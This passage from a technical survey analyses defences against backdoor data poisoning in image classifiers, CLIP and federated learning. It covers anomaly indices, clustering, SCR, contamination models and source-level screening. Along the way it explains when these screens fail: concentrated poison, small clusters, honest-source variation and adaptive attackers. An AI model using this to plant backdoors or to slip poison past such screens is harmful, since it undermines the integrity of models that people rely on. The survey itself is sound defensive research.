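The sizes alone are not enough because some pairs of clean classes are so similar that a small change turns one into the other, which Xiang and colleagues call an intrinsic backdoor. UMD therefore also measures transferability by adding the trigger found for one pair to pictures from another pair's source class and counting how many the model assigns to that second pair's target class. In these attacks, all the attacked pairs share one trigger, so a trigger recovered from one should work on the others. UMD then searches for a set of pairs whose triggers transfer well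 to each other and badly to pairs outside the set.

Some set always comes out of this search, even from a clean model, so UMD tests whether its triggers are unusually small. It takes the reciprocal of each trigger's size, which puts small triggers in the upper tail, and computes

r = (median inside the set − median outside the set) / (1.4826 × MAD outside the set)

The MAD excludes the suspected pairs. The cutoff for r rises with the number of pairs outside the set, using the same correction as the Hampel rule. For 85 pairs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the cutoff is 3.24.

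Across the attacks on CIFAR-10, UMD correctly flagged 91% of the attacked models, compared with 31% for Neural Cleanse and 74% for K-Arm, the best of the other methods. K-Arm's figure is inflated because Xiang and colleagues chose its threshold using models they knew to be clean or attacked. UMD also correctly identified 90% of the clean models as clean.

Leaving the suspects out of the MAD probably accounts for only a small part of this. By the formula for a one-sided cluster, five attacked pairs in 90 would inflate the MAD by about 7%, and ten by about 17%. Selecting pairs seems to matter much more. When Xiang and colleagues skipped that step and applied a MAD rule to all the pairs, the rule flagged all ten clean models.

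### From a class to the examples in it

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu applied the anomaly index to individual examples. They rotated the phase of some radio signals and relabelled them, trained a network to recognize signal types, and examined the activations in its last hidden layer. They varied the poisoned share from 6% to 60%. The MAD rose with the poisoned share, but at the low end of that range, with 48 poisoned signals per label, the MADs of clean and poisoned signals did not differ significantly.

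This is partly how the MAD is meant to behave. A tight cluster that makes up 6% of a normally distributed group raises the group's MAD by at most 8%, however far away the cluster is. The MAD is therefore a good scale for judging other numbers, but a change in it is not a reliable sign of poisoning. The trigger may also have been weaker with so few examples, since the attack needed about 100 to succeed more than 90% of the time.

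Clustering looked much better in the same study. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu made a low-dimensional map of the activations with 80 poisoned signals, and a classifier separated the clean points from the poisoned ones with over 98% accuracy. But they trained that classifier on labels showing which points were poisoned. A defender does not have those labels and would still have to find the two groups, even though they were clearly separate.

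### Splitting a class in two

Chen and colleagues' activation clustering method tries to find the groups by using k-means to split each class in two. In Severi and colleagues' summary, the defender then discards the smaller cluster.

Whether k-means finds the poison depends on which split makes the two groups most compact. Separating a poisoned cluster from the clean examples lowers the average squared distance to the group centre by ε(1 − ε)Δ², the amount that the cluster added to the variance. Cutting normally distributed clean data in half across their widest direction lowers it by (2/π)σ², or 0.64σ², where σ is the standard deviation in that direction. So k-means should prefer the poison roughly when

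ε(1 − ε)Δ² > 0.64σ²

with both distances in the same units. For the marked planes, which make up 9.1% of the bird class, the two means must be about 2.8σ apart. If the poison is only 1% of the class, they must be 8σ apart. Below that distance, k-means divides the clean examples by something like background, and the smaller half is a pile of honest pictures.

Every class can be split into two groups, so the defender also has to decide whether a split indicates poisoning. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* uses fixed rules. It keeps a class whole if the smaller group holds more than 35% of the examples and the class is at most 1.5 times the median size, or if the class has fewer than ten examples. Otherwise it marks the more compact group as suspicious, regardless of size. A clean class that splits 70–30 therefore loses one of its groups, possibly the larger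 one, although a later step tries to recover the good examples.

SCAn (Tang and colleagues, 2021) replaces such rules with a statistical test. It models each representation as a part that identifies the class plus a part that varies between examples, and assumes that the varying part has the same covariance in every class. For each class, it measures how much better two groups with different means fit the data than one group does. It then compares this improvement across classes using the median and MAD, so deciding whether a split is meaningful goes back to the first stage, finding the suspicious class.

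The shared covariance changes which split gains more. In the earlier example with varied backgrounds, where the planes were 10 away in one of the narrow directions, plain k-means gains 8.3 per example by separating the planes and 64 by splitting the birds by background, so it splits by background. SCAn measures distance with the clean covariance, as the Mahalanobis distance does. Separating the planes still gains 8.3, but splitting by background gains only 0.64.

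SCAn can fail when its assumption doesn't hold. A clean class with two natural subgroups can look poisoned, and a class that varies more than the others distorts the comparison. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, SCAn flagged almost no clean examples, but it failed to identify the attacked class in seven of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and in three of nine on each of two datasets with more classes. One of the attacks it missed on all three datasets was TaCT, which Tang and colleagues also devised. TaCT's trigger works only on pictures from chosen source classes, and the attacker adds "cover" pictures from other classes, with the trigger added but the correct labels kept.

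### Why a tight cluster can have a sparse neighbourhood

Another way to find a cluster is to measure how crowded the area around each example is. A common measure is the k-distance, the distance from an example to its kth nearest neighbour. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) divides an example's k-distance by the k-distance of each of its k neighbours and averages the results. A value well above 1 means the example lies in a sparser area than its neighbours.

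*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoned images have far sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones in CLIP, a kind of model that learns to match images with captions. It also describes the poisoned images as tightly clustered and far from everything else. Examples in a tight cluster should have small k-distances, but sparse neighbourhoods mean large ones.

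These findings are compatible because the screen looks for each pair's 16 nearest neighbours only within a random batch of 2,048 image–caption pairs. The smallest attack poisoned 0.01% of about 2.3 million pairs, or about 230 images, so a batch contains 0.2 of them on average. A poisoned image that appears in a batch is therefore usually the only one there, and all its neighbours are clean and distant, even though the full dataset contains about 229 other poisoned images close to it.

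If the sample contains m members of the cluster, each has m − 1 others nearby. When m is at most k, the kth neighbour is outside the cluster and the k-distance is large. When m is larger than k, the kth neighbour is usually another member, and the k-distance depends on how closely the members are packed.

Huang and colleagues' results at a 10% poisoning rate, where a batch has about 205 poisoned images, fit this well. They measure detection by the AUC, the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. SLOF's AUC was 63% with k = 16 and 99.99% with k = 256, which reaches beyond the cluster.

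Their results at lower poisoning rates don't fit this pattern as well. At 1% and 5%, a batch contains about 20 and 102 poisoned images. Both numbers are larger than k = 16, yet the k-distance still had an AUC of 100% and SLOF had one above 99.8%. The poisoned images must have been farther from one another than clean images were from their own neighbours, at least until the batch contained enough poisoned images to bring them closer together. So a cluster with more than k images isn't necessarily dense, and its tightness has to be judged against the clean data.

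The 500 near-identical planes in the earlier example, at Δ = 10 with 64 whitened features, form a dense cluster. For k = 16, the k-distance is about 0 for a plane and 9 for a typical bird, so a defender would catch every plane by flagging very small distances but none by flagging large ones. For k = 600, a plane's nearest neighbours include 101 birds, and the k-distance is about 11 for a plane and 10 for a typical bird. Planes now have the larger distances, as an outlier test requires, but the two groups would overlap because birds vary.

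A score's ranking can even reverse as the poisoning rate increases. Huang and colleagues also tried local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Its AUC was 99.29% at a poisoning rate of 0.01% but 0.01% at a rate of 5%. At the higher rate, it still separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly, but it ranked the poisoned ones at the bottom instead of the top. A defender who doesn't know the size of the cluster should therefore check both ends of a density score's ranking, or try several values of k.

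With a ResNet-50 image encoder, the k-distance had an AUC of at least 96.7% against each of ten attacks. With a vision transformer, the AUC fell as low as 69% on a clean-label attack, although that attack succeeded only 19% of the time.

The screen also turned up a cluster that apparently nobody had planted. The unpoisoned dataset contained 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. Huang and colleagues used a search based on Neural Cleanse to find a pattern that made their model match 92% of test images to that caption. A similar pattern worked 99% of the time on a publicly released model trained on a larger dataset.

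### How SCR combines the two stages

SCR, a method from Yang and colleagues, starts with a model trained on the suspect data. It then uses a clean reference set to remove ordinary variation before looking for a cluster.

1. **Reconstruction.** Rebuild each example's representation as a weighted average of clean references from the same class. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and the program chooses them separately for each example to get as close as possible.
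2. **Residual.** Subtract the rebuilt representation from the real one.
3. **Mixture.** Fit two groups to the residuals of each class. The first has its centre fixed at zero, which is where clean residuals should be. The second has its centre at some shift u, which the program estimates along with the group's share of the class. Both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction.
4. **Class gate.** Measure the length of u in each class, scaled for the number of features, and compare the classes by median and MAD. Only classes with unusually long shifts go on to the next step.
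5. **Directional score.** Score each example in those classes by how far its residual extends along u, and flag those above a cutoff calibrated on the references.

The example with varied backgrounds shows why the reconstruction helps. Suppose the references have background values from −20 to 20. A bird with a background value of 8 is easy to rebuild, so its residual is about 0. A plane with the same background leaves a residual of 10 in the trigger direction, because no mixture of clean birds has the trigger. If the defender subtracted the class mean instead, the bird would be left with 8 and would be much harder to distinguish from the plane.

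A bird with a background value of 30 lies outside the range of the references, so it also has a residual of 10, as large as the plane's. But this residual points in the background direction, and few other birds have residuals like it, so it contributes little to u and the bird scores low along u.

Fixing the first group at zero also means that SCR can in principle work even when most of a class is poisoned, because the references show where the clean examples should be. K-means and SCAn instead find two groups and then identify the poisoned one, usually by assuming that it is smaller.

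The gate divides by the unscaled MAD and uses a cutoff of 10, which corresponds to a robust z-score of 6.7. This is much stricter than Neural Cleanse's cutoff of 2. On unpoisoned versions of all three test datasets, no class passed the gate and SCR removed nothing.

### SCR and eight other detectors

Yang and colleagues ran 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. They included only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time. The table shows the average true and false positive rates in percent.

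| Detector | What it examines | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | How predictions shift when random neurons are switched off | 74.1 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 2.5 | 53.0 / 4.1 |
| SCAn | Two groups within a class | 40.0 / 0.0 | 65.9 / 0.0 | 65.7 / 0.0 |
| Beatrix | Unusual products of activations | 81.2 / 3.9 | 37.4 / 3.7 | 53.7 / 10.6 |
| FLARE | Unusual activations across all layers | 41.3 / 10.3 | 52.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 0.3 |
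| AGPD | Gradients of activations | 71.2 / 4.1 | 43.3 / 0.2 | 63.9 / 15.8 |
| Confusion training | Examples the model can still fit while learning from deliberately mislabelled data | 80.3 / 2.8 | 62.0 / 1.3 | 87.0 / 1.2 |
| SPECTRE | Robustly whitened representations | 86.0 / 3.1 | 65.6 / 0.6 | 66.1 / 0.3 |
| SAM-Beatrix | Beatrix, after training that strengthens the backdoor's activations | 83.2 / 5.0 | 68.8 / 5.1 | 77.8 / 5.0 |
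| SCR | Shared shift in the residuals | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 |

SCR caught at least 98% of the poison in every attack, while each of the other methods caught less than 80% in at least one attack on each dataset. PSBD did better than SCR against a simple patch attack on CIFAR-10, catching all the poison while SCR caught 98.2%.

SCR's lead on the two larger datasets is partly due to the test setup. Both datasets have only 500 pictures per class, so in 14 of the 18 attacks on them, poisoned pictures make up about half or more of the target class. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100, for example, 2,500 poisoned pictures join 500 clean ones. Yang and colleagues told SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned pictures, and in three such attacks it caught 82–83% of the poison, about the same as the 83% that removing 2,500 of the 3,000 pictures at random would have caught.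 In two of the attacks on Tiny ImageNet, the reported rates imply that SPECTRE removed nearly every clean picture in the class. Robust statistics assume that most of the data is clean, so when most of a class is poisoned, they can flag the clean pictures instead.

CIFAR-10 is the fairer test, because the poison is a minority of the target class in nearly all of the attacks. SCR still does much better there, but SPECTRE was at a disadvantage because it removed only as many pictures as the attacker had poisoned, whereas Hayase and colleagues removed 1.5 times as many in their own tests. SPECTRE's false positive rate also looks too high in the table. For one attack, Yang and colleagues give 32.9%, but removing the stated number of pictures would give 3.29%, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. Correcting it lowers SPECTRE's average false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 3.1% to 0.6%.

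SCR's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 is 1.96% of the clean data, or about 970 pictures. If only the attacked class passes the gate, they all come from that class, which loses about a fifth of its clean pictures.

### Which parts of SCR matter

Yang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of SCR. Without the gate, SCR caught just as much poison but flagged 47% of the clean data on CIFAR-10, 56% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on Tiny ImageNet. Much as with k-means, the problem is that the program fits the shift u to the examples in each class, so even in a clean class it finds a direction along which some of them score high. The references did not influence that direction, so they score lower along it, and a cutoff based on them is too low for the rest of the class.

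The direction matters as much as the gate. Scoring examples by the size of the residual instead reduced the true positive rate to 70% on CIFAR-10, 16% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on Tiny ImageNet. The size includes everything the references don't account for, and in a representation with many features, most of that is unrelated to the trigger.

They also tried simpler reconstructions. Subtracting the mean of the references caught 91%, 77% and 44% of the poison on the three datasets. The last figure is exactly four-ninths, which suggests that the gate found the attacked class in only four of the nine attacks. Subtracting only the nearest reference caught 18% on CIFAR-10 and flagged no examples, poisoned or clean, on the other two datasets. Subtracting a single reference adds that reference's own peculiarities to the residual.

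The SCR results come from a preprint and cover only attacks with one target class. The gate works only if most classes are clean, so an attack on half of them could defeat it the same way it defeats Neural Cleanse. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

The references may also be hard to get. Detection improved little beyond about 30 references per class and was worse with very few. Thirty is 0.6% of a CIFAR-10 class but 6% of a CIFAR-100 class, and Tiny ImageNet needs 6,000 in total. People can check images by eye, but Severi and colleagues point out that confirming an example is clean in security data takes expert analysis. They designed their screen to work without clean references. It looks for dense clusters in a few chosen features and isolates the suspicious ones step by step. They report that it cut attack success by up to 90%.

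### Why the same method gets different rates

Published detection rates for the same method can differ enormously. Activation clustering separated more than 99% of the poison in Chen and colleagues' tests, but it caught far less when Lin and colleagues ran it on handwritten digits with uneven classes. They made nine digits rarer than the tenth and relabelled some of the rare digits as the common one. The true positive rate was 61.8% when the common digit was twice as frequent as each of the others, and it fell to 57.2%, 31.5% and 0.1% when the common digit was 10, 100 and 200 times as frequent.

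This is partly because ε depends on the size of the target class, so it varies more widely when class sizes are uneven. The table again assumes that the poisoned examples equal 1% of the dataset and enter the target class from outside.

| Dataset | Poisoned share of the target class (ε) |
|---|---|
| 100 equal classes | 50% |
| Ten equal classes | 9.1% |
| Ten classes, target twice the size of each other class | 5.2% |
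| Ten classes, target 10 times the size | 1.9% |
| Ten classes, target 200 times the size | 1.0% |

By the rough condition for k-means, the two means must be 3.6σ apart when the target class is twice the size of the other classes and 7.9σ apart when it is 200 times their size. Two sets of tests that can both be described as "1% poisoning" are at opposite ends of the table. Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 are at the top, where methods fail because the poison is no longer a minority. Lin and colleagues' tests are at the bottom, where the poisoned cluster is too small for k-means to split it off.

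The share of poison cannot account for everything that Lin and colleagues observed. They also tested SCALE-UP, which checks each picture separately by brightening it and seeing whether the model's prediction changes. When the common digit was 100 times as frequent, SCALE-UP caught all of the poison but also flagged 84.3% of the clean data. At 200 times, it caught 0.1% of the poison. SCALE-UP doesn't look for clusters, so a small cluster shouldn't make it fail. The model may have learned the trigger differently, or SCALE-UP's cutoff may have stopped working.

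Lin and colleagues' method, RPP, also scores each picture separately. It adds random noise to the picture several times and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A strong trigger keeps the prediction steady, so RPP flags pictures whose probabilities change unusually little compared with a clean calibration set. It doesn't need to choose a suspicious class, so small and noisy classes should affect it less. Lin and colleagues report that it detects poison more accurately than 12 other defences, especially when classes are uneven.

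Yang and colleagues did not include RPP among the eight methods they compared against, and all three of their datasets had equal-sized classes before the attack. SCR's gate compares the length of a fitted shift across classes, and that shift will be noisier in a class with 50 examples than in one with 5,000.

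## When contamination is not independent

Many guarantees in robust statistics assume that each example is corrupted independently of the rest, which is rarely true of poisoned data. Poisoned examples tend to resemble each other, and an attacker may also copy them from clean examples, submit them all through one account or upload them within an hour. The attacker may also spread them unevenly across classes. Adding 1,000 poisoned pictures to CIFAR-10 contaminates about 2% of the dataset, but the poisoned share of a single class can range from zero to 17%.

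### Three models of contamination

In Peter Huber's 1964 model, each example is bad with probability ε, independently of the others. Good examples come from the clean distribution, and bad ones come from a second distribution, which can be anything. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out that the number of bad examples is then random, with an average of εN among N examples and no upper limit. This randomness hardly matters in a large dataset. With ε = 1% and 50,000 examples, the number of bad examples averages 500, with a standard deviation of 22.

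Huber's model allows poisoned examples to form a tight cluster, since the contaminating distribution can be concentrated at a single point. The masking formulas in the earlier sections describe mixtures of this kind, so they still hold when the poisoned examples look alike. However, the model excludes poison that depends on which clean examples are in the dataset.

*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) compares two stronger attackers. An oblivious attacker fixes the poisoned examples before seeing any clean data, but can coordinate them with one another. For example, someone might mark 500 of their own aircraft photographs and upload them without seeing the rest of the dataset. An adaptive attacker sees the whole clean sample first and then replaces any fraction ε of the examples, for instance by downloading the dataset, picking 500 of its pictures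 and altering them.

The adaptive attacker can do more damage with the same number of examples, because they also choose which clean examples to remove. The median and MAD still work, but less well. With normally distributed clean scores and ε = 10%, replacing a random tenth of the scores with high-scoring poison moves the median to 0.14 and the scaled MAD to 1.15, as calculated earlier. Replacing the middle tenth moves them to 0.25 and 1.29. A cluster at Δ = 10 then has a robust z-score of 7.6 instead of 8.6, and a cutoff of 3 flags a cluster's centre from Δ = 4.1 instead of 3.6.

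Canonne and colleagues also note that estimating the mean of normal data with d features to within α takes on the order of d/α² examples against either attacker, and that the same seems to hold for covariance estimation and linear regression.

When the defender only wants to test whether the clean mean is zero or at least α away from it, an adaptive attacker can force the defender to use more examples than an oblivious one. If the number of features d is very large, the best possible test needs about dε³/α⁴ examples against an oblivious attacker and dε²/α⁴ against an adaptive one, ignoring logarithmic factors. At ε = 1%, the adaptive case needs a hundred times as many. This difference is mostly theoretical, though, because the test that needs fewer examples takes too long to compute, and Canonne and colleagues give evidence that no efficient test can match it. If the clean data can follow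 only one of two distributions, the defender needs about the same number of examples against either attacker after a small rescaling of ε, according to *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves more generally that any method that works against an oblivious attacker also works against an adaptive one, provided the defender collects a much larger sample and runs the method on a random part of it. The attacker then can't tell which examples the method will use. However, the paper's bound on the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the number of examples the method needs. For a method that needs 1,000 examples, the bound is on the order of a trillion, before other factors. The paper also shows that some tasks do require a much larger sample, so the theorem is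 little help with a dataset of fixed size.

### A thousand poisoned examples in ten classes or in one

Even if Huber's model holds for the whole dataset, a defender who screens class by class can assume the same ε for each class only if poisoning is independent of the label, because the model allows all the bad examples to be in one class.

If contamination is independent, 1,000 poisoned pictures fall into the ten CIFAR-10 classes at about 100 each, with a standard deviation of 9.5. A class will almost never get fewer than 70 or more than 130. The table compares this with the case where an attacker puts all 1,000 in the bird class. The last two rows use the rough condition for k-means and the spectral filter's theorem from earlier sections, with distances in units of the largest clean standard deviation.

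| | About 100 in each class | All 1,000 in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of an affected class (ε) | 2.0% | 16.7% |
| Ceiling on the z-score | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Δ needed to reach a z-score of 3 | 3.4 | never |
| Δ needed to reach a robust z-score of 3 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Distance at which k-means prefers the poison | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| Distance at which the spectral guarantee applies | 17.5 | 6.0 |

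Concentrating the poison prevents the z-score from detecting it and makes it somewhat harder to find with the median and MAD, but much easier to find with methods that detect groups of examples. A defender who fears a concentrated attack should use one of these group-detection methods.

The wrong assumption also causes problems when the defender removes a fixed number of examples. A defender who expects 100 poisoned pictures in each of ten classes might remove 1.5 times that number, or 150, from each class. If all 1,000 poisoned pictures are in the bird class, at least 850 remain, and the other nine classes lose 1,350 clean pictures.

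### Poison that resembles itself, and clean data that does too

Near-identical poisoned examples get near-identical scores, so a cutoff tends to catch all of them or none. This makes a published detection rate ambiguous. Suppose researchers test a screen on ten attacks with 500 poisoned examples each and report a true positive rate of 90%. The screen may have missed 10% of the poisoned examples in every attack, or it may have caught every example in nine attacks and none in the other. The standard error of the rate would be 0.4 percentage points if the 5,000 outcomes were independent, but 9.5 points if the screen catches or misses each attack as a whole, because there are then only ten independent outcomes.

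Clean data also contains tight clusters. They form when a photographer uploads a burst of nearly identical shots, a shop photographs one mug in 40 colours, or someone cuts a video into frames. Huang and colleagues found such a cluster, of 798 birthday cakes, in an unpoisoned dataset. If 300 frames of one bird video end up among 5,000 pictures, they affect the mean, the covariance and the distances between neighbours exactly as 300 poisoned pictures in the same places would, because the formulas don't account for where a cluster came from.

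Near-duplicates don't change the average number of false alarms, but they make the number far more variable. If a screen flags each of 5,000 independent clean examples with probability 1%, it flags 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 7. If the examples instead form 50 blocks of 100 near-duplicates, and each block passes or fails together, the average is still 50 but the standard deviation is 70. About 60% of the time the screen flags nothing, and about 9% of the time it flags 200 or more. A defender who ran it once on clean data and saw no flags would learn very little about the screen's false positive rate.

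Removing near-duplicates before screening helps with the video frames but doesn't remove the 500 marked planes, which are different pictures that are similar only in the trained model's internal representations. The defender can use Chen and colleagues' retraining check to test whether the labels in the remaining clusters are right.

An attacker who makes poison from pictures already in the dataset creates pairs of near-duplicates, one clean and one poisoned. In raw pixels, the nearest neighbour of a marked plane is its original, so a search for isolated pictures misses it. A search for suspiciously close pairs finds both members, so half of the pictures it flags are clean, which is a different kind of swamping from the one caused by distorted estimates. The labels distinguish the two pictures, because the original is labelled "plane" and the copy is labelled "bird". If the attacker alters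 a picture in place, there is no original to compare it with, and removing the poison leaves the original class with one fewer picture than it had before the attack.

Copying also breaks the assumption behind many cutoffs that the clean reference set is unrelated to the poison. If a poisoned example is a copy of a reference and has the same label, it lies unusually close to the reference set. A screen that measures distance to the nearest reference will then score it as safer than a typical clean example, and the true positive rate falls below what the defender calculated for unrelated data.

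### Poison from a few sources

Many datasets record who supplied each example, which can reveal poison that no score for single examples would catch. Suppose 100 sources supply 500 examples each, and five of the sources are 20% poisoned. Each of those five contains 100 poisoned examples, for a total of 500, or 1% of the data. Clean examples' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and poisoned examples' scores have the same standard deviation but mean Δ = 1.

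Screening examples one by one does not work here. With a cutoff of 3.5, the MAD rule catches about three of the 500 poisoned examples and flags about 23 clean ones.

Source averages are much more informative. The mean of 500 scores has a standard error of 1/√500, or about 0.045, and poison raises the mean of a bad source by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is about 4.5 standard errors. In general, the shift is fΔ√n standard errors, where f is the poisoned share of the source and n is its number of examples.

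The defender can compare the 100 averages by median and MAD, as earlier methods compared classes. The five bad sources raise the MAD by about 6%, and a typical one has a robust z-score of 4.1. A cutoff of 3.5 catches 3.8 of the five on average, with about a 2% chance of flagging any honest source. Masking lowers the ordinary z-score of a typical bad source to 3.0.

Flagging a source doesn't identify which of its examples are poisoned. At Δ = 1, each source's 100 poisoned examples are mixed in with 400 clean ones, so dropping all five sources removes 2,000 clean examples along with the 500 poisoned ones. Dropping a source flagged by mistake removes 500 clean examples. It may be better to ask the contributor, or to inspect the source using other features, before deleting anything.

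Comparing group means works here only because the examples are grouped by the origin of the poison. If the defender split the 50,000 examples randomly into 100 groups, each would contain about five poisoned examples, and its mean would shift by 0.2 standard errors. All the groups would shift by about the same amount, so comparing them would not reveal the poison.

Random splits of a class fail for the same reason. Dividing the 5,500 pictures in the bird class into ten parts puts about 50 marked planes in each, give or take six. The poisoned share stays close to 9.1% in every part, so everything that depends on it, including the ceiling on the z-score and the drift of the median, also stays about the same. Blanc and Valiant's random subsample stops an attacker from exploiting the details of the sample, but it too leaves the poisoned share as it was.

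A random sample escapes the cluster only if it is tiny. Ten pictures from the bird class have a 39% chance of containing no planes, but 50 have less than a 1% chance. (Methods such as FastMCD start from small random subsets for this reason.)

### When honest sources differ

So far the honest sources have differed only by chance, but real contributors use different cameras, write about different subjects and make different mistakes. If the true source means have a standard deviation of τ, the observed means have a standard deviation of √(1/500 + τ²), so the same shift of 0.2 stands out less.

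| τ | Shift of a bad source, in standard deviations of honest source means | Typical robust z-score of a bad source | Bad sources caught out of five, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | almost none |

Differences of a tenth of a standard deviation are enough to hide the attack, and nobody would notice them by looking at the examples. Collecting more data from each source hardly helps. With τ = 0.1, going from 500 to 5,000 examples per source raises the shift from 1.8 to just under 2.0 standard deviations, and it can never exceed 2.

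At τ = 0.1, the standard deviation of honest sources' means is about 2.4 times their standard error of 0.045. If the defender had ignored τ and judged each source only by its standard error, a cutoff of 3.5 standard errors would have flagged about 15% of honest sources. The MAD across sources avoids this swamping because it measures how much the sources actually vary, but the same adjustment lets the bad sources through.

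The defender can avoid this problem by comparing each source with its own past. Suppose the defender has 500 examples from each source from before the attack, and the differences between sources are stable. Subtracting each source's old mean from its new one cancels those differences, however large they are. The result has a standard error of 0.063, so the poison shifts it by 3.2 standard errors.

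*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* screens data by source in federated learning, where many devices (clients) train a shared model without sending their raw data to a server. Each client averages its representations of the examples with the suspected target label and sends only the average to the server, which screens the averages with SPECTRE. The paper proves that this removes most of the bad clients if their averages are far enough from those of the good clients. However, the proof assumes that the averages are independent draws from two normal distributions, which is Huber's model again with clients in place of examples.

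Bad sources may not be independent of each other either. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, point out that industrial sensors often come from only a few suppliers and that many share the same vulnerability. An attacker who can compromise one of these sensors can compromise the rest with almost no extra effort. The number of bad sources can then jump from none to a majority, which makes the median across sources fail.

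Attackers who know how a screen works have defeated outlier-based screens in tests. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) found that one such attack on a clustering-based screen worked especially well when data differed between clients.

### Learning from untrusted batches

In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) worked out how much grouping by source can help in principle. They imagine a phone keyboard that learns from millions of users which words follow which, while a few users conspire to corrupt its suggestions.

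Each user supplies a batch of n examples, and each example is one of a finite list of values, such as words. A fraction b of the batches is bad. The attacker can put anything in these, and may look at the good batches first. Each good batch comes from a distribution that differs from the target by at most η, where the difference is roughly the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event.

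Even with infinitely many batches, the smallest possible error is of the order

η + b/√n

When η = 0, a method that pools the examples without regard to batch cannot get its error below about b. If 5% of the batches are bad and each batch has 500 examples, taking the batches into account lowers this minimum error from 0.05 to roughly 0.002.

Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, explain where the √n comes from. An attacker who controls individual examples can disguise one distribution as another by changing a share of the examples equal to the distance between the two distributions. For instance, changing 1% of the tosses makes a fair coin look like one that lands heads 51% of the time. In batches of 10,000 tosses, however, the share of heads has a standard deviation of only half a percentage point. The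 averages for the two coins are therefore two standard deviations apart, and the attacker has to corrupt a large share of the batches to hide the difference.

Qiao and Valiant's algorithms were impractical. The one that allows for differences between honest users takes time exponential in the number of possible values and is guaranteed to work only when fewer than one batch in 900 is bad. Jain and Orlitsky (2019) found a fast algorithm in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*.

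1. Take a set of values, such as some group of words, and compute how often it occurs in each batch. Then take the median of these frequencies across batches.
2. Give a batch a score of zero if its frequency is close to the median, and otherwise the square of its distance from it.
3. If the scores add up to too much, delete batches at random, with probability proportional to their scores, until the total is small. Each deleted batch is bad with a probability of at least 95%.
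4. Find another set of values on which the batches look suspicious, and repeat until there are none.

Step 4 is the hard step because k values have 2ᵏ subsets. For each subset, Jain and Orlitsky compare the observed variance of the frequencies across batches with p(1 − p)/n, the variance that honest batches should have if p is the average frequency. Bad batches raise the observed variance much more than the predicted one. An optimization program finds a subset where the gap between the two is at least 56% of the largest possible.

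The plain spectral filter fails when clean data vary a lot in some irrelevant direction. Jain and Orlitsky's method avoids this problem by subtracting the expected variance, which can be calculated because the data are counts. There is no formula for the expected variance of representations, so a defender has to estimate the clean variance instead, as SPECTRE does.

On simulated data, the method did nearly as well as averaging only the good batches, and it still gave accurate estimates when 49% of the batches were bad. Attacks were hardest to handle when the bad batches were at an intermediate distance from the target, because those farther away were easy to remove and those closer did little harm.

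The proven bound is much weaker than these results. It has a constant of 100, so with 5% bad batches it beats the pooled floor of b only when each batch has more than about 30,000 examples. The cutoff in step 2 is similarly loose. For batches of 500, a frequency has to be 0.32 from the median, at least 14 standard deviations, before it scores anything. (Jain and Orlitsky chose the settings for their experiments by simulation instead.)

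A cutoff that loose would pass all five bad sources in the example above. They move the overall mean by only 0.01, which is harmless when estimating a mean, but their 500 poisoned examples may be enough for a backdoor. The b/√n guarantee covers only the error in the final estimate, so a method can meet it without finding every bad source.

Later work mostly extends the rate to more realistic settings. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) gets close to the rate with an algorithm that needs steeply more computation as the error approaches the best possible. Kamath and colleagues reach b√(log(1/b)/n) in polynomial time while protecting the privacy of each user's whole batch. The extra factor, √(log(1/b)), is about 1.7 when 5% of batches are bad, and they give evidence that a broad class of fast methods cannot avoid it.

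*Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (Ng, Berrett and Yu, 2026) extends the theory to heavy-tailed numerical data, using a version of Huber's model in which a whole batch is bad with probability b. If the clean data have only a finite variance, contamination can cause an error of about √(b/n), or 0.01 standard deviations in the running example, compared with 0.002 for normal data. If the fourth moment is also finite, the rate for normal data returns once b exceeds roughly 1/n. When batches differ in size and privacy requirements, the most informative group of similar batches determines the best possible error, up to logarithmic factors, so in some cases a method can ignore most of the data with almost no loss of accuracy.

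None of these results removes η, the difference between honest sources. Kamath and colleagues' method tolerates such differences, but its error grows in proportion to them. If honest users differ from the target by 0.01, that outweighs the 0.002 from the bad batches, and larger batches cannot reduce it. τ imposed the same limit on the source averages. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that differences between honest sources also lower the breakdown point. When machines that train a model together hold different data, a share of bad machines below one half can be enough to defeat any method.

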